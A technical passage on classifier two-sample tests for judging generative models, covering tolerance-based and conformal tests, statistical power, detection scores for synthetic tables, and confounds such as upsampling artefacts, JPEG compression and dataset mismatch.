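A p-value or z-score depends on both the size of the error and the amount of data, so it is a poor measure of a model's quality. With more test samples, the p-value can shrink even though the model is no worse. An accuracy of 50.5% on 100,000 test samples has a p-value of about 0.0008, compared with 0.03 for 53% on 1,000 samples, although the estimated gap from chance is only a sixth as large.

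One answer is to choose a tolerance in advance and reject the model only if the gap is clearly larger. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, developed such a test using AUC. Their test evaluates classifiers that output probabilities by comparing real labels with labels sampled from a classifier's predictions, but the same reasoning applies to generative models. The null hypothesis is that the best possible classifier for telling real from generated data has an AUC below 1/2 + δ, where δ is the tolerance. The tester trains a classifier on one part of the data, computes its AUC on the other, subtracts 1/2 + δ, and divides by the standard error. At the 5% level, the tester rejects the model if the result is above 1.645. A poor classifier can't cause extra false alarms, because its long-run AUC never exceeds the best classifier's.

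With 1,000 real and 1,000 generated test images, an AUC of 0.56 has a standard error of about 0.013. The ordinary test rejects the model, with z of about 4.6. But if the tester had decided to accept an AUC of up to 0.55, the excess is only 0.01 and z is about 0.8, so the test does not reject the model. With 100,000 images of each kind and the same AUC, the standard error falls to 0.0013 and the tester rejects the model even with the 0.55 limit. If the best possible AUC were 0.52, which is below that limit, more data would not lead to rejection.

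The tester can also report the smallest tolerance that the test does not reject. In the smaller sample above, it is 0.06 minus 1.645 standard errors, or about 0.039. This gives a 95% lower confidence bound of 0.539 on the best possible AUC, and readers can decide whether that is too much. Chen and Lei calculated this tolerance for two methods of recognising handwritten digits, both 95% accurate, and got 0.12 for a random forest and 0.014 for XGBoost. The random forest's predicted probabilities were therefore clearly further from the truth. The XGBoost result is less conclusive, because the lower bound could also be small if the classifier missed a difference.

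Splitting the data leaves fewer samples for training the classifier and for testing. Chen and Lei recover some of the loss by cross-fitting. They divide the data into five folds, score each fold with a classifier trained on the other four, and average the five AUCs. The five classifiers share most of their training data, so the usual argument for a normal approximation fails. A different argument works if the training method is stable, meaning that changing a single training sample barely alters the classifier's output. In 500 simulations at each of three sample sizes, with a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the observed rate was 3.6% to 5.2% for cross-fitting and 4.4% to 5.4% for a single split. Cross-fitting had more power at every sample size.

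A tolerance works when a small error does little harm. But physicists searching for new particles may use a generative model to predict what known processes would produce, and even a small error in that prediction can look like a discovery. For these cases, Badaracco and colleagues build the model's uncertainty into the null hypothesis. Their test rejects the model only if the data are inconsistent with every version of it that its training sample could plausibly have produced. With this change, the median p-value in the normal-distribution example stayed near 0.5 even with a million test samples. On simulated particle collisions, the same model remained acceptable on test sets up to ten times larger than without the change.

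The method needs a reliable estimate of the uncertainty in all of the model's parameters. Badaracco and colleagues could calculate one for mixtures of Gaussians in a few dimensions, but when they used an ensemble of trained models to estimate the uncertainty of neural networks, their estimate was too small to prevent false rejections on large test sets. Allowing for this uncertainty also accounts only for errors caused by limited training data. If the model has the wrong form, more training data will not fix it, and a large enough test set will still reveal the error.

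## When a failure to detect a difference means something

Held-out accuracy close to one half can mean that the generated samples match the real ones, or only that the classifier is too weak to tell them apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab found that a test can miss even an obvious difference. When they compared papers on Bayesian inference with papers on deep learning, their neural network test detected the difference in every trial. One version of a rival method, the mean embedding test, detected it in only 3% of trials, barely more often than it raised false alarms.

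A failure to detect a difference is therefore informative only if the test had a good chance of finding one large enough to matter.

### Calculating power

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give an approximate formula for the power of a test based on accuracy:

power = Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here ε is the classifier's expected accuracy minus one half, n is the number of test samples, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The value of z depends on the false alarm rate and is 1.645 for a rate of 5%. The numerator is √n times the amount by which the expected accuracy exceeds the rejection threshold.

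Take the model that never produces beaches, which make up 10% of the real photographs. The ideal classifier is 55% accurate, so ε is 0.05. A classifier that recognises only half of the beaches reaches 52.5%, and one that recognises a fifth of them reaches 51%. At a 5% false alarm rate, the formula gives these values:

| Long-run accuracy | Power with 200 test samples | With 1,000 | With 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
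| 55% | 41% | 94% | over 99% |
| 52.5% | 17% | 47% | 94% |
| 51% | 9% | 16% | 35% |

With 200 test samples, even the ideal classifier detects the fault less than half the time. With 1,000, a pass is fairly good evidence against a fault of this size if the classifier is ideal, but weak evidence if it recognises only half the beaches. Halving a classifier's lead over chance roughly quadruples the number of test samples it needs. For 90% power, the ideal classifier needs about 850 samples, and the one that recognises half the beaches about 3,400.

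The tester usually has a fixed number of real samples to divide between training and testing. More training data makes the classifier more accurate but leaves fewer samples for testing. Suppose there are 2,000 samples, half of them real, and the classifier would reach 51% accuracy after training on 200 of them, 54% after 1,000 and 55% after 1,800. Testing on the remaining samples gives a power of 21%, 81% and 41% respectively. The even split has the highest power of the three, although training on 1,800 samples produces a more accurate classifier.

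The best split depends on the type of classifier. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that a flexible classifier can find more complicated patterns than a simple one but needs more training data. They used a neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 units and saw no significant improvement from making it more flexible. However, their problems were fairly small, and a network that size would be a poor choice for raw photographs.

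### What a classifier test wastes

Training a classifier seems a roundabout way to test whether two distributions differ, because the classifier has to learn how they differ. Ramdas and colleagues asked how much power a test loses this way in a case simple enough to analyse. They considered two Gaussians with the same known covariance and possibly different means. The classifier is Fisher's linear discriminant, which estimates both means and draws a flat boundary halfway between them.

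Suppose we have 1,000 real and 1,000 generated samples, each consisting of 10,000 measurements, and the two means are one standard deviation apart. If we knew the means, we could classify 69% of new samples correctly. A linear discriminant trained on half the data reaches only about 53%, because it has to estimate 10,000 averages from 500 samples of each kind. But three percentage points above chance is enough for the test on the other half to have a power of about 63%. No test can guarantee a power above about 96%.

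The classifier test is worse, but its relative disadvantage doesn't grow with the number of measurements. With a hundred times as many measurements and the same separation, both tests need about ten times as many samples, whereas learning to classify accurately takes about a hundred times as many. A test can therefore detect a difference long before its classifier is accurate. The classifier test is rate-optimal, meaning it needs at most a constant multiple of the smallest possible sample. In the 2021 version of the paper, Kim and colleagues put that multiple at √π, or about 1.8, when the two samples are the same size.

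Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*, extended the theory well beyond Gaussians with different means. They proved that for several broad classes of distribution, including distributions over a finite set of outcomes and distributions with smooth densities, some classifier test needs close to the smallest possible number of samples. They had expected that reducing each sample to a yes or no would lose too much information, because a 99% sure prediction then counts the same as a 51% sure one. For finite outcomes, the classifier only has to compare how often each outcome occurred in the first half of the data. The theorem does not guarantee that a neural network trained in the usual way will do as well.

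They also found that the most accurate classifier need not give the most powerful test. Their test compares the share of real samples that the classifier calls real with the share of generated samples that it calls real. If those shares differ by *s*, the number of test samples needed is roughly proportional to

(1/s) × (1 + τ/s)

where τ measures how much a single answer varies. For a share *p* the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and τ is the smaller of the two variances. A classifier that answers "real" about half the time has a τ near 1/4, so it needs a number of samples proportional to 1/s². If it answers "real" only rarely, τ can be as small as *s* or smaller, and the number is proportional to 1/s.

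For example, suppose 53% of real photographs show outdoor scenes, including 4% that show snow. The model produces 47% outdoor scenes and no snow, but otherwise matches the real photographs. The most accurate classifier calls every outdoor picture real and is right 53% of the time. Another classifier calls only snow scenes real and is right 52% of the time. With 200 real and 200 generated test images, the more accurate classifier has a power of about 33%, and the snow classifier about 90%. In samples of this size, chance could easily produce a difference between 53% and 47%, but it would rarely produce eight snow scenes among the real images and none among the generated ones.

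The same comparison greatly improves the small beach test. With 100 real and 100 generated test images, the ideal classifier will call about ten real images "real" and no generated ones. A permutation test rejects the null hypothesis if there are at least five such images, which happens about 98% of the time. The formula gave 41% because it assumes coin-flip noise in every answer. But this classifier gives the same answer for about 95% of the test images, and a constant answer is right exactly half the time on a test set with equal numbers of real and generated images.

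Gerber and colleagues therefore advise testers to look for unbalanced classifiers with a large separation instead of just minimising the error rate. A tester could use the training data to choose the classifier's threshold for answering "real".

### Using ranks instead of a threshold

A badly placed threshold can hide a difference that the classifier has learned to detect. Suppose a network gives real images scores of around 0.8 and generated images scores of around 0.7. With a threshold below both scores, it labels nearly everything real, so its accuracy is close to 50% even though it scores real images higher than generated ones.

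The conformal C2ST, which Bansal and colleagues presented at ICML in 2026, uses that order and ignores the threshold. The main version works as follows:

1. Train a real-versus-generated classifier as usual, and use its output as a score that is higher for samples that look more real.
2. Score one held-out generated sample.
3. Score a number of held-out real samples, called the calibration sample.
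4. Find the generated sample's rank, which is the share of all these scores that fall below its own, with ties broken at random.
5. Repeat with new calibration samples for every other generated sample in the test set.
6. Test whether the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the model is perfect, the generated sample is one more draw from the real distribution. It is equally likely to take any rank among the real samples, so the ranks are uniform however poor the classifier is. This controls the false alarm rate at any sample size. If generated samples tend to score lower than real ones, their ranks bunch towards zero. Bansal and colleagues then test whether the ranks are uniform using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of ranks below a value and the share expected under a uniform distribution.

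With many calibration samples, the average rank is 1 minus the AUC, so the test's power depends on how well the classifier orders the samples. Bansal and colleagues proved that if the estimated density ratio has a typical error of ε, the expected rank moves towards one half by at most order ε^(2/3), so small errors in the classifier have a limited effect.

They illustrate the method with two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, one centred at the origin and the other shifted right by 0.5. The best boundary is the vertical line x = 0.25, which classifies about 60% of the points correctly. They then make the classifier worse in two ways.

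First they slid the boundary sideways. If it moves 2 units to the right, nearly every point lies on the same side and accuracy falls to about 51%, so the ordinary test loses most of its power. But each point's score is its distance to the boundary, so sliding the boundary changes every score by the same amount. The scores stay in the same order, so the AUC remains 0.64 and the conformal test loses no power.

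Then they rotated the boundary, which does change the order. At 60 degrees the AUC falls to about 0.57. At 90 degrees the boundary is horizontal, and the score depends only on a point's height, which has the same distribution in both clouds. The power of the conformal test is then 5%, exactly its false alarm rate. Using ranks can correct for a misplaced threshold, but it can't help when the score contains no information about the difference.

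Real classifiers usually fall between these extremes. Bansal and colleagues tested a biased diffusion model that reconstructs galaxy images from distorted observations, and weakened the classifier by mixing its trained weights with random ones. When the mixture was 80% random, the ordinary test detected the bias in 40% of trials and the conformal test in 86%. At 95% random, neither test was useful, with detection rates of 6% and 2%.

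Drawing new calibration samples for every test point can require a lot of real data. With 1,000 generated samples and 50 calibration samples for each, the tester needs 50,000 real ones. A simulator can often produce that many easily, but a collection of photographs may be too small. Bansal and colleagues therefore also studied a version that uses one calibration sample throughout and tests whether the average rank is below one half, which amounts to testing whether the AUC is above one half. This version needs no more data than the ordinary test, and it detected the galaxy bias in 74% of trials with the 80% random classifier. However, its false alarm rate is guaranteed only for large samples.

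### Detection scores for synthetic tables

Weak classifiers cause particular trouble in research on synthetic tables, such as artificial patient records or bank transactions. People can't judge a row of numbers by eye as they can a picture, so researchers rely on automatic scores. *Row Conditional-TGAN for generating synthetic relational databases* (2022) gives the formula for one that is built into the Synthetic Data Vault, a popular software toolkit:

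score = 1 − [2 × max(0.5, AUC) − 1]

An AUC of 0.5 gives a score of 1, the best possible, and an AUC of 1 gives a score of 0. *TabSCM* (Jacob, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2026) follows the toolkit's procedure to compare its generator with rivals, though its formula leaves out the minimum AUC of 0.5.

*Benchmarking the Fidelity and Utility of Synthetic Relational Data* (Hudovernik, Jurkovič and Štrumbelj, 2024) reports that the classifier used to compute the score is most often logistic regression. Logistic regression multiplies each column's value by a weight and converts the sum into a probability. If every column has the same average in the real and synthetic tables, the best weights are all zero and the classifier can only guess. Logistic regression can't detect a wrong combination of values unless the tester adds that combination as an extra column.

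Hudovernik and colleagues showed that a classifier can miss severe errors in a table. They split a real table in half, treating one half as real data and the other as the output of a perfect generator. Then they copied the second half and shuffled each column separately. In a table of people, this could produce retired six-year-olds while keeping the overall mix of ages and the number of retired people correct. Logistic regression gave the perfect table and the shuffled one the same score. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees and can detect unrealistic pairings of values, separated the shuffled rows from real ones almost perfectly.

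The same thing happens with the output of actual generators. Zarkadis and Douligeris (2026), in *Machine Learning for Network Attacks Classification and Statistical Evaluation of Adversarial Learning*, generated artificial records of network traffic and tested them with both logistic regression and a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. The scores in this table come from putting their AUCs into the toolkit's formula:

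| Generator | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest | Score, logistic regression | Score, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTGAN-2 | 0.509 | 0.642 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| XGB-DF | 0.528 | 0.651 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| DistilGPT2 | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| PATE-CTGAN | 0.632 | 1.000 | 0.74 | 0.00 |

The first three generators look nearly perfect when tested with logistic regression, and the fourth looks fairly good. The random forest detected clear faults in the first three and distinguished the fourth's output from real data every time. These results are consistent because an AUC gives only a lower bound on the total variation distance. For CTGAN-2, that bound is about 0.01 with logistic regression and about 0.15 with the random forest.

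Some researchers now use stronger classifiers. In *What's Wrong with Your Synthetic Tabular Data?*, Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025) compared three types of classifier on synthetic versions of eleven datasets, produced by six generators. Carefully tuned XGBoost models consistently did better than logistic regression and random forests. *XGenBoost* (2026) tries 32 XGBoost settings on a separate validation set before computing the AUC on the test set, which makes the classifier stronger without raising the false alarm rate.

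But XGBoost is not always strong enough either. Kindji, Fromont and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Tabular Data Detection In the Wild*, trained classifiers on rows from 14 tables at once. For the diffusion model TabSyn, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.52, XGBoost 0.72 and a transformer 0.82, all with the same numerical encoding of the columns. When they turned each row into text and counted three-word sequences, logistic regression reached 0.84 and XGBoost only 0.53. So a classifier's strength depends on how the tester presents the data as well as on the algorithm. The generators had trained on the complete tables, including the real rows in the test set, so these AUCs don't show how well the generators would match new data.

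The toolkit's formula raises any AUC below 0.5 to 0.5, which can also hide copying. If a generator copies its training data and the tester uses the same data as the real sample, some real rows in the classifier's training set will have synthetic copies in its test set. A classifier that has memorised such a row as real will wrongly label the copy as real. Hudovernik and colleagues found that accuracy fell well below 50% when they tested an exact copy in this way, but the toolkit rated the copy as perfect because of the 0.5 minimum. Without that minimum, an AUC of 0.4 would give a score of 1.2, which would at least alert the tester.

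### Positive controls

A classifier's good reputation therefore doesn't show whether it could have found a fault in this dataset. The tester can find out by planting a known fault and checking whether the test detects it. Laboratory scientists call this a positive control. The shuffled table is one example, and logistic regression failed to detect the shuffling.

For a model of photographs, the tester can take two sets of held-out real images and remove the beach photos from one. The tester then repeats the procedure on these sets, with the same type of classifier and the same numbers of training and test images as in the real test. An accuracy of about 52.5%, instead of the ideal 55%, would suggest that the classifier recognises only half the beach photos, and the power formula then shows that 1,000 test images are too few.

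One successful detection could be luck, so it is better to repeat the control on different random splits. If the test detects the fault in 20 out of 20 independent trials, its power is at least 86%, with 95% confidence. Splits of the same small collection overlap, so they are not fully independent and the result is less certain.

Varying the size of the fault shows the smallest one that the test can reliably detect. Bansal and colleagues did this with the galaxy images by gradually increasing the bias from 0, for an exact model, to 1, for the fully biased one. With a well-trained classifier, the tests rejected the model in these percentages of 50 trials:

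| Bias | Ordinary C2ST | Conformal, shared calibration | Conformal, new calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 24% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 28% | 50% | 66% |
| 0.7 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first row checks for false alarms, since there is no difference to detect. If a new model of this kind passed the ordinary test, we could be fairly confident that it did not have a bias of 0.8, but a bias of 0.6 would still be quite possible. Passing the conformal test with new calibration samples would also make a bias of 0.7 unlikely.

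The planted faults should resemble the ones the tester worries about, because a classifier that easily detects blur may not detect that a type of scene is missing. In other experiments, Bansal and colleagues shifted averages, widened distributions, distorted the relations between variables and removed whole modes. For photographs, a tester might remove a rare subject from one set, thin out the unusual examples of a common subject in another, and add a faint grid to a few images in a third. If the test detects the grid but not the missing subject, a pass is evidence against artefacts of that kind but provides little evidence about lost diversity.

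## What the classifier sees: pixels, file formats and features

In a paper presented in 2017, Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried their test on GANs and found that it could not distinguish good models from bad ones. They trained a series of DCGANs, an early convolutional type of GAN, on photographs of bedrooms and of faces. Training lasted from 1 to 200 passes through the data, and the largest networks had eight times as many filters per layer as the smallest, so the quality of the pictures varied a great deal. On raw pixels, every test they tried separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the pictures looked. All the models left a faint checkerboard pattern in their images, which was enough for the classifiers to identify them as generated.

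### How upsampling makes a checkerboard

The generator in a GAN usually builds an image by starting with a small array of numbers and enlarging it several times, typically doubling the width and height each time. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the checkerboard pattern to the usual enlarging operation, called transposed convolution or deconvolution. This operation multiplies each value in the small array by a grid of weights, the kernel, and adds the result to a patch of the larger array. The stride is the distance between the starting points of neighbouring patches.

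With a kernel three values wide and a stride of two, the first value in a row adds to positions 0, 1 and 2 of the larger row, the next to positions 2, 3 and 4, and the next to 4, 5 and 6. Away from the ends, even positions therefore receive two contributions and odd positions receive one. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so a pixel receives one, two or four contributions, in a pattern that repeats every two pixels.

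A network could learn weights that cancel the pattern, but networks rarely cancel it completely. The patches overlap evenly if the kernel's width is a multiple of the stride, but Odena and colleagues found that networks with even overlap often learn kernels that cause similar patterns. Several enlarging layers in a row can add patterns at several scales. The checkerboard appeared even in the output of untrained generators with random weights, so it comes from the architecture, not the data. When Odena and colleagues instead enlarged the array by copying each value to its neighbours and then applied an ordinary convolution, the visible pattern disappeared.

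Some trace remains even then. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, explained why in terms of frequencies. Both ways of doubling a row of N values amount to inserting a zero after each value and then applying a filter. If X(k) is the strength of frequency k in the original row, the row with zeros has

X′(k) = X′(k + N) = X(k), for k from 0 to N − 1

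The longer row therefore contains a second, exact copy of the original spectrum, which adds false high-frequency detail. The filter has to remove this copy, but a learned kernel may not. Copying values to their neighbours acts as a fixed filter that removes much of it but not all. A stronger filter would also remove fine detail that real photographs have, and the classifier could then recognise the generated image by its blur.

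Zhang and colleagues also showed that a classifier can work from these traces alone. They passed real photographs of horses through a generator trained to reproduce its input as closely as possible, so that the originals and the copies showed the same horses, and trained a classifier to tell the two sets apart by their spectra. They then tested it on images from CycleGAN, a GAN that has the same generator architecture and converts one kind of picture into another, such as zebras into horses. Although the classifier had never seen a CycleGAN image, it averaged 94% accuracy across 14 kinds of picture. When the training photographs showed zebras instead, the average was 80%.

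Newer generators leave traces of their own. In *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?*, Ristori, Bindini and colleagues (2026) trained a separate classifier for each of 40 generative models, including GANs, diffusion models and transformers, on four image datasets. Depending on the dataset, the classifiers recognised on average 91% to 99% of the generated images and 94% to 99% of the real ones. But the face classifiers labelled only 0.03% of faces from the other generators as generated, because each had learned the signature of just one generator.

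### Classifying features instead of pixels

As a remedy, Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained the real-versus-generated classifier on features instead of pixels. They computed these features by passing all the images, real and generated, through ResNet-34, a network already trained to name the objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The scores now differed from one DCGAN to another, so the test could rank the DCGANs, although they conceded that such a ranking is hard to check objectively.

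The generator in the earlier example leaves a faint grid on its images and never produces beaches. The grid alone lets a classifier reach 100% accuracy, which hides the missing beaches. With features that capture beaches but not the grid, the best possible accuracy would fall to 55%.

The same filtering can hide faults that matter. Computing features from an image can't add information about where the image came from, so the total variation distance (TV) between the real and generated features is never larger than the TV between the images, and may be much smaller. Passing a test on features therefore shows only that the features match. A network trained to label objects learns to give the same label when textures or outlines change slightly, and as Ristori and colleagues point out, many generator faults are changes of this kind. The features also depend on the categories the network learned.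 One of the two datasets in the 2017 experiment consisted of faces, but ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so an error in the shape of a mouth might barely change the features.

Using features instead of pixels also doesn't necessarily lower the classifier's scores. Ristori and colleagues repeated their experiment with features from DINOv2, a network trained on a very large image collection without labels. The classifiers still recognised 95% to 99% of the generated images and 94% to 98% of the real ones. They also recognised 70% to 85% of images from generators they had not trained on, compared with at most 31% for the classifiers trained on pixels. DINOv2's features evidently preserve some of the differences between generated images and real photographs that are common to many generators.

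### Discarding detail on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which details a pretrained network discards. In *The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (October 2026), Rafi, Rosa and colleagues discarded details in ways that are easier to understand. They blurred, cropped or shrank both the real and the generated images, or replaced them with simplified drawings. After each change, they trained new classifiers from scratch and recorded the best test accuracy. If the generators got only fine texture wrong, accuracy should have dropped to 50% once the texture was gone.

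They used four collections of real images:

- MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits, against an early GAN called ACGAN
- CelebA, small pictures of celebrities' faces, against a DCGAN
- FFHQ, 70,000 high-quality photographs of faces, against a GAN (StyleGAN2), a variational autoencoder (VD VAE) and a latent diffusion model (LDM)
- GenImage, which pairs ImageNet photographs with the output of text-to-image models, here Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, Wukong and Midjourney

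They also ran controls on the digits. When they trained classifiers to separate two random halves of the real digits, accuracy stayed at chance. When they altered one set almost invisibly, for example with a very slight blur, accuracy was above 90%. The classifiers could therefore detect subtle differences without giving false positives.

The faces in FFHQ give the clearest results, because all three generators had trained on FFHQ itself. Each classifier trained on 112,000 images of 256 by 256 pixels and was tested on 28,000. These are the best accuracies:

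| What the classifier received | StyleGAN2 | VD VAE | LDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face shrunk to 64×64 pixels | 99.8% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| Face shrunk to 16×16 | 86.2% | 91.9% | 73.7% |
| Face shrunk to 4×4 | 58.4% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Face shrunk to one pixel | 52.6% | 57.0% | 54.7% |
| Central 4×4 pixels only | 96.3% | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Strong blur (σ = 20 pixels) | 74.0% | 83.0% | 64.8% |
| Very strong blur (σ = 40) | 63.0% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
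| Edge map | 91.7% | 95.0% | 99.8% |
| Map of face regions | 76.1% | 70.3% | 67.8% |
| Positions of 68 facial landmarks | 78.3% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| Crop around the eyes | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

We can learn little about the shapes of faces from the crops. The central 16 pixels of an image keep their original texture, so 96% accuracy shows that StyleGAN2 leaves traces even in a tiny patch. The eyes also keep their texture, as do the noses and mouths that Rafi and colleagues cropped in the same way. A classifier could use texture to recognise all of these as generated, even if their shapes were perfect.

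Shrinking or blurring the images gives better evidence, because it removes most of the texture. At 16 by 16 pixels a face is little more than a few patches of colour, yet the classifiers still reached accuracies of 74% to 92%, which imply a TV of at least about 0.47 to 0.84. These generators therefore got something wrong in the broad colours and layout of faces. However, some software shrinks an image by reading only a few of the original pixels instead of averaging each block, so traces of the texture can survive. Blurring doesn't have this problem, and the classifiers did well on the blurred faces too.

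The edge maps and region maps are harder to interpret because programs drew them from the original images, so fine artefacts could have affected the maps. LDM was the easiest of the three to detect from edge maps and the hardest from region maps. We would expect this if the edge detector picked up LDM's texture, but the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

Rafi and colleagues treat accuracies of 50% to 55% as chance, and conclude that real and generated images become indistinguishable only when almost no content is left. Their abstract gives faces shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels as an example, but the accuracies there are 58% to 69%. Even average colour alone was enough to tell StyleGAN2's faces from real ones, though only barely, with an accuracy of 52.6%. By the standards of a C2ST, that is still far from chance. With 28,000 test images, the standard deviation of a guessing classifier's accuracy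 is 0.3 percentage points, so 52.6% is almost nine standard deviations above 50%.

Each accuracy is a lower bound on the best possible accuracy, and some may be well below it. On StyleGAN2's faces at 16 by 16 pixels, one network reached 67% and another 86%. In the CelebA experiment, the highest accuracy reached on blurred faces rose from 92% at σ = 10 to 96% at σ = 30. Extra blurring can't add information, so the increase must come from differences in how well the classifiers trained.

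The simpler datasets show the same pattern. One classifier still classified 80% of the digits correctly after a blur of σ = 5, and accuracy came close to 50% only when the digits were barely visible. On CelebA, accuracy was 90% even at 4 by 4 pixels. That DCGAN was a weak generator, however, since it had trained for only ten passes through the data.

The newest generator in the study is a version of Midjourney from 2023, and StyleGAN2 dates from 2020. The 40 models that Ristori and colleagues tested in the same month also date from 2023 or earlier. Neither study shows how well the image generators of 2026 would do.

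### When the real images are the wrong ones

On GenImage, Rafi and colleagues found classifier accuracies that look even worse for the generators: 78% to 91% at 16 by 16 pixels, 69% to 81% at 4 by 4, and 59% to 69% at a single pixel. But these models were not meant to reproduce ImageNet. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web, and its GenImage images were made by prompting it with the names of ImageNet's categories. ImageNet is therefore the wrong reference set for Stable Diffusion.

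*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) measured how easily a classifier can separate image collections with no generator involved. The paper used a million images from each of three large web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, to train a network to identify which collection an image came from. Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. The network was 82.0% accurate on the original images, 71.0% on edge maps, 69.8% on maps of the objects in each scene, and 48.5% when given only an image's average colour. The differences between the collections include YFCC's darker pictures and DataComp's many digital graphics.

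These are three-way accuracies, so we can't compare them directly with the two-way accuracies on GenImage. But they show that a classifier can still separate two sets of images after heavy abstraction, even when no generator error is involved. Zeng and colleagues also trained a separate diffusion model on each collection, and a classifier was 77.6% accurate at identifying which of the three models had produced an image. Generated images evidently keep the look of the collection their model was trained on. Even a perfect model of LAION would therefore probably fail a test against ImageNet.

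The GenImage accuracies thus reflect both the generators' errors and the differences between the collections, and the study cannot separate the two. A tester could estimate the effect of the collections by shrinking and blurring photographs from LAION and ImageNet in the same way, then training classifiers to tell the LAION photographs from the ImageNet ones.

### Compression and image size

Real and generated images can also differ in file format and size. GenImage's real photographs are JPEGs of many sizes, and its generated images are square PNGs in a few fixed sizes. JPEG saves space by rounding off fine detail, which leaves traces in the pixels, while PNG preserves every pixel exactly.

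*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) showed that classifiers trained on GenImage learn these differences. Compressing the generated images made the classifiers label more of them as real, but this could have been because compression destroyed the generators' traces. Grommelt and colleagues therefore gave uncompressed real photographs from FFHQ to a classifier trained on Midjourney's images. The classifier labelled 80% of them as real, rising to 95% after very light JPEG compression and 100% after strong compression. These photographs had no generator traces to destroy, so the classifier must have treated compression itself as a sign of a real photograph.

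Classifiers also made more mistakes on real photographs that were about the same size as the generated images they had trained on. For example, a classifier trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images did well on most real photographs but poorly on very small ones.

To match the files, Grommelt and colleagues then kept only real photographs with the most common JPEG quality and with sides of about 500 pixels, compressed the generated images to the same quality, and used equal numbers of real and generated images from every ImageNet category. They trained new classifiers on this smaller set and tested them on all eight of GenImage's generators. Average accuracy rose from 72% to 83% for one type of network and from 74% to 86% for another. But when a classifier trained on Stable Diffusion was tested on Wukong, whose images are the same size as Stable Diffusion's, accuracy fell by about 7 percentage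 points.

The rise and the fall both happened because the classifier had relied on file differences. A classifier that does this performs badly on generators whose images have other sizes, so matching the files helped it to generalise. Where the training and test images shared the same file differences, those differences had inflated the score, so matching the files lowered it. A C2ST always trains and tests on the same generator, so the usual risk is an inflated score, but in this case file differences accounted for only a small part of the accuracy.

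In some datasets, differences in file format could account for all of a classifier's accuracy. *Fusion Under Component Failure*, a 2026 paper on detecting generated images, reports that in a collection of real FFHQ faces and generated StyleGAN faces, all the real files share one JPEG quantisation table and all the generated files share a different one. This table, stored in the file's header, sets how coarsely each frequency is rounded. A program could separate the two groups perfectly by reading only the headers. One detector had an AUC of 0.996 on this collection, but it is unclear how much of that came from the faces.

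Zhou and Wang (2026), in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, found a much smaller effect. They re-encoded 1,500 GenImage images as JPEGs of the same quality, which changed the AUCs of the detection scores they tested by at most 0.01. But those scores weren't trained on GenImage, so they couldn't have learned its file differences, whereas a C2ST trains a new classifier on the files being tested. Re-encoding did change the apparent effect of compression on detection. With the original files, one score's AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 after strong compression. With the re-encoded files, the rise was half as large.

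Re-encoding also matches the images imperfectly, as Grommelt and colleagues note, because the real photographs have then been JPEG-compressed twice and the generated images once.

Rafi and colleagues took some of these precautions with GenImage. They cropped the real photographs to squares, resized everything to 256 by 256 pixels and saved it all as PNG. This removed differences in file headers and dimensions, but PNG preserves any JPEG traces already in the pixels. Resizing also removed more fine texture from the images that shrank more. A typical real photograph went from 375 pixels to 256, Stable Diffusion's images from 512 and Midjourney's from 1,024. They describe a control in which a classifier tries to separate two halves of the real photographs, but it can't reveal these problems because both halves had the same history of compression and resizing.

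File history could therefore explain some of the accuracy on large or lightly altered images. It is less likely to explain the accuracy at 4 by 4 pixels, where little trace of compression should survive. At that size, the mismatch between ImageNet and the models' training data is a more serious concern.

Text can have the same problem. Suppose a tester compares equal numbers of product reviews by people and by a language model, and half of the human reviews are longer than 100 words. If the tester's program stops the model after 100 words, a classifier that only counts words can label the longer reviews human and the rest generated. It will be right about half of the human reviews and all of the generated ones, for an accuracy of 75%. The model could have written perfect reviews if the program had let it finish. Formatting can be an even stronger cue, for example if the program that collected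 the human reviews removed their bullet points but the generated reviews still have theirs.

The tester can fix this by cutting every review off at 100 words and removing the formatting from both sets. But if the model itself ends reviews too early, their shortness is a real fault, and the cut would hide it. Before matching the two sets on any property, the tester has to know whether the model or the data handling caused the difference.

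### When every model scores near 100%

Even with perfectly matched files, a classifier can saturate, meaning that it is so accurate that its score can't be used to compare models. When Rafi and colleagues gave their classifiers 64-by-64 crops of the FFHQ images, accuracy rounded to 100.0% for all three generators. If a model leaves a trace in every image, like the faint grid in the earlier example, that is enough to make the TV 1, however good the pictures are. Using more data or a better classifier therefore won't help compare two such models.

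Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommended two solutions to this problem, though they did not test either. One is to use a margin classifier with a finite norm. The finite norm limits how fast the classifier's score can change as the image changes, so the gap between its scores for real and generated images depends on how much the images differ. Suppose one generator adds a grid with an amplitude of one grey level to every image, and another adds the same grid with an amplitude of two. For a linear classifier whose weights have a fixed norm, the gap would be twice as large for the second generator, whereas accuracy would be 100% for both.

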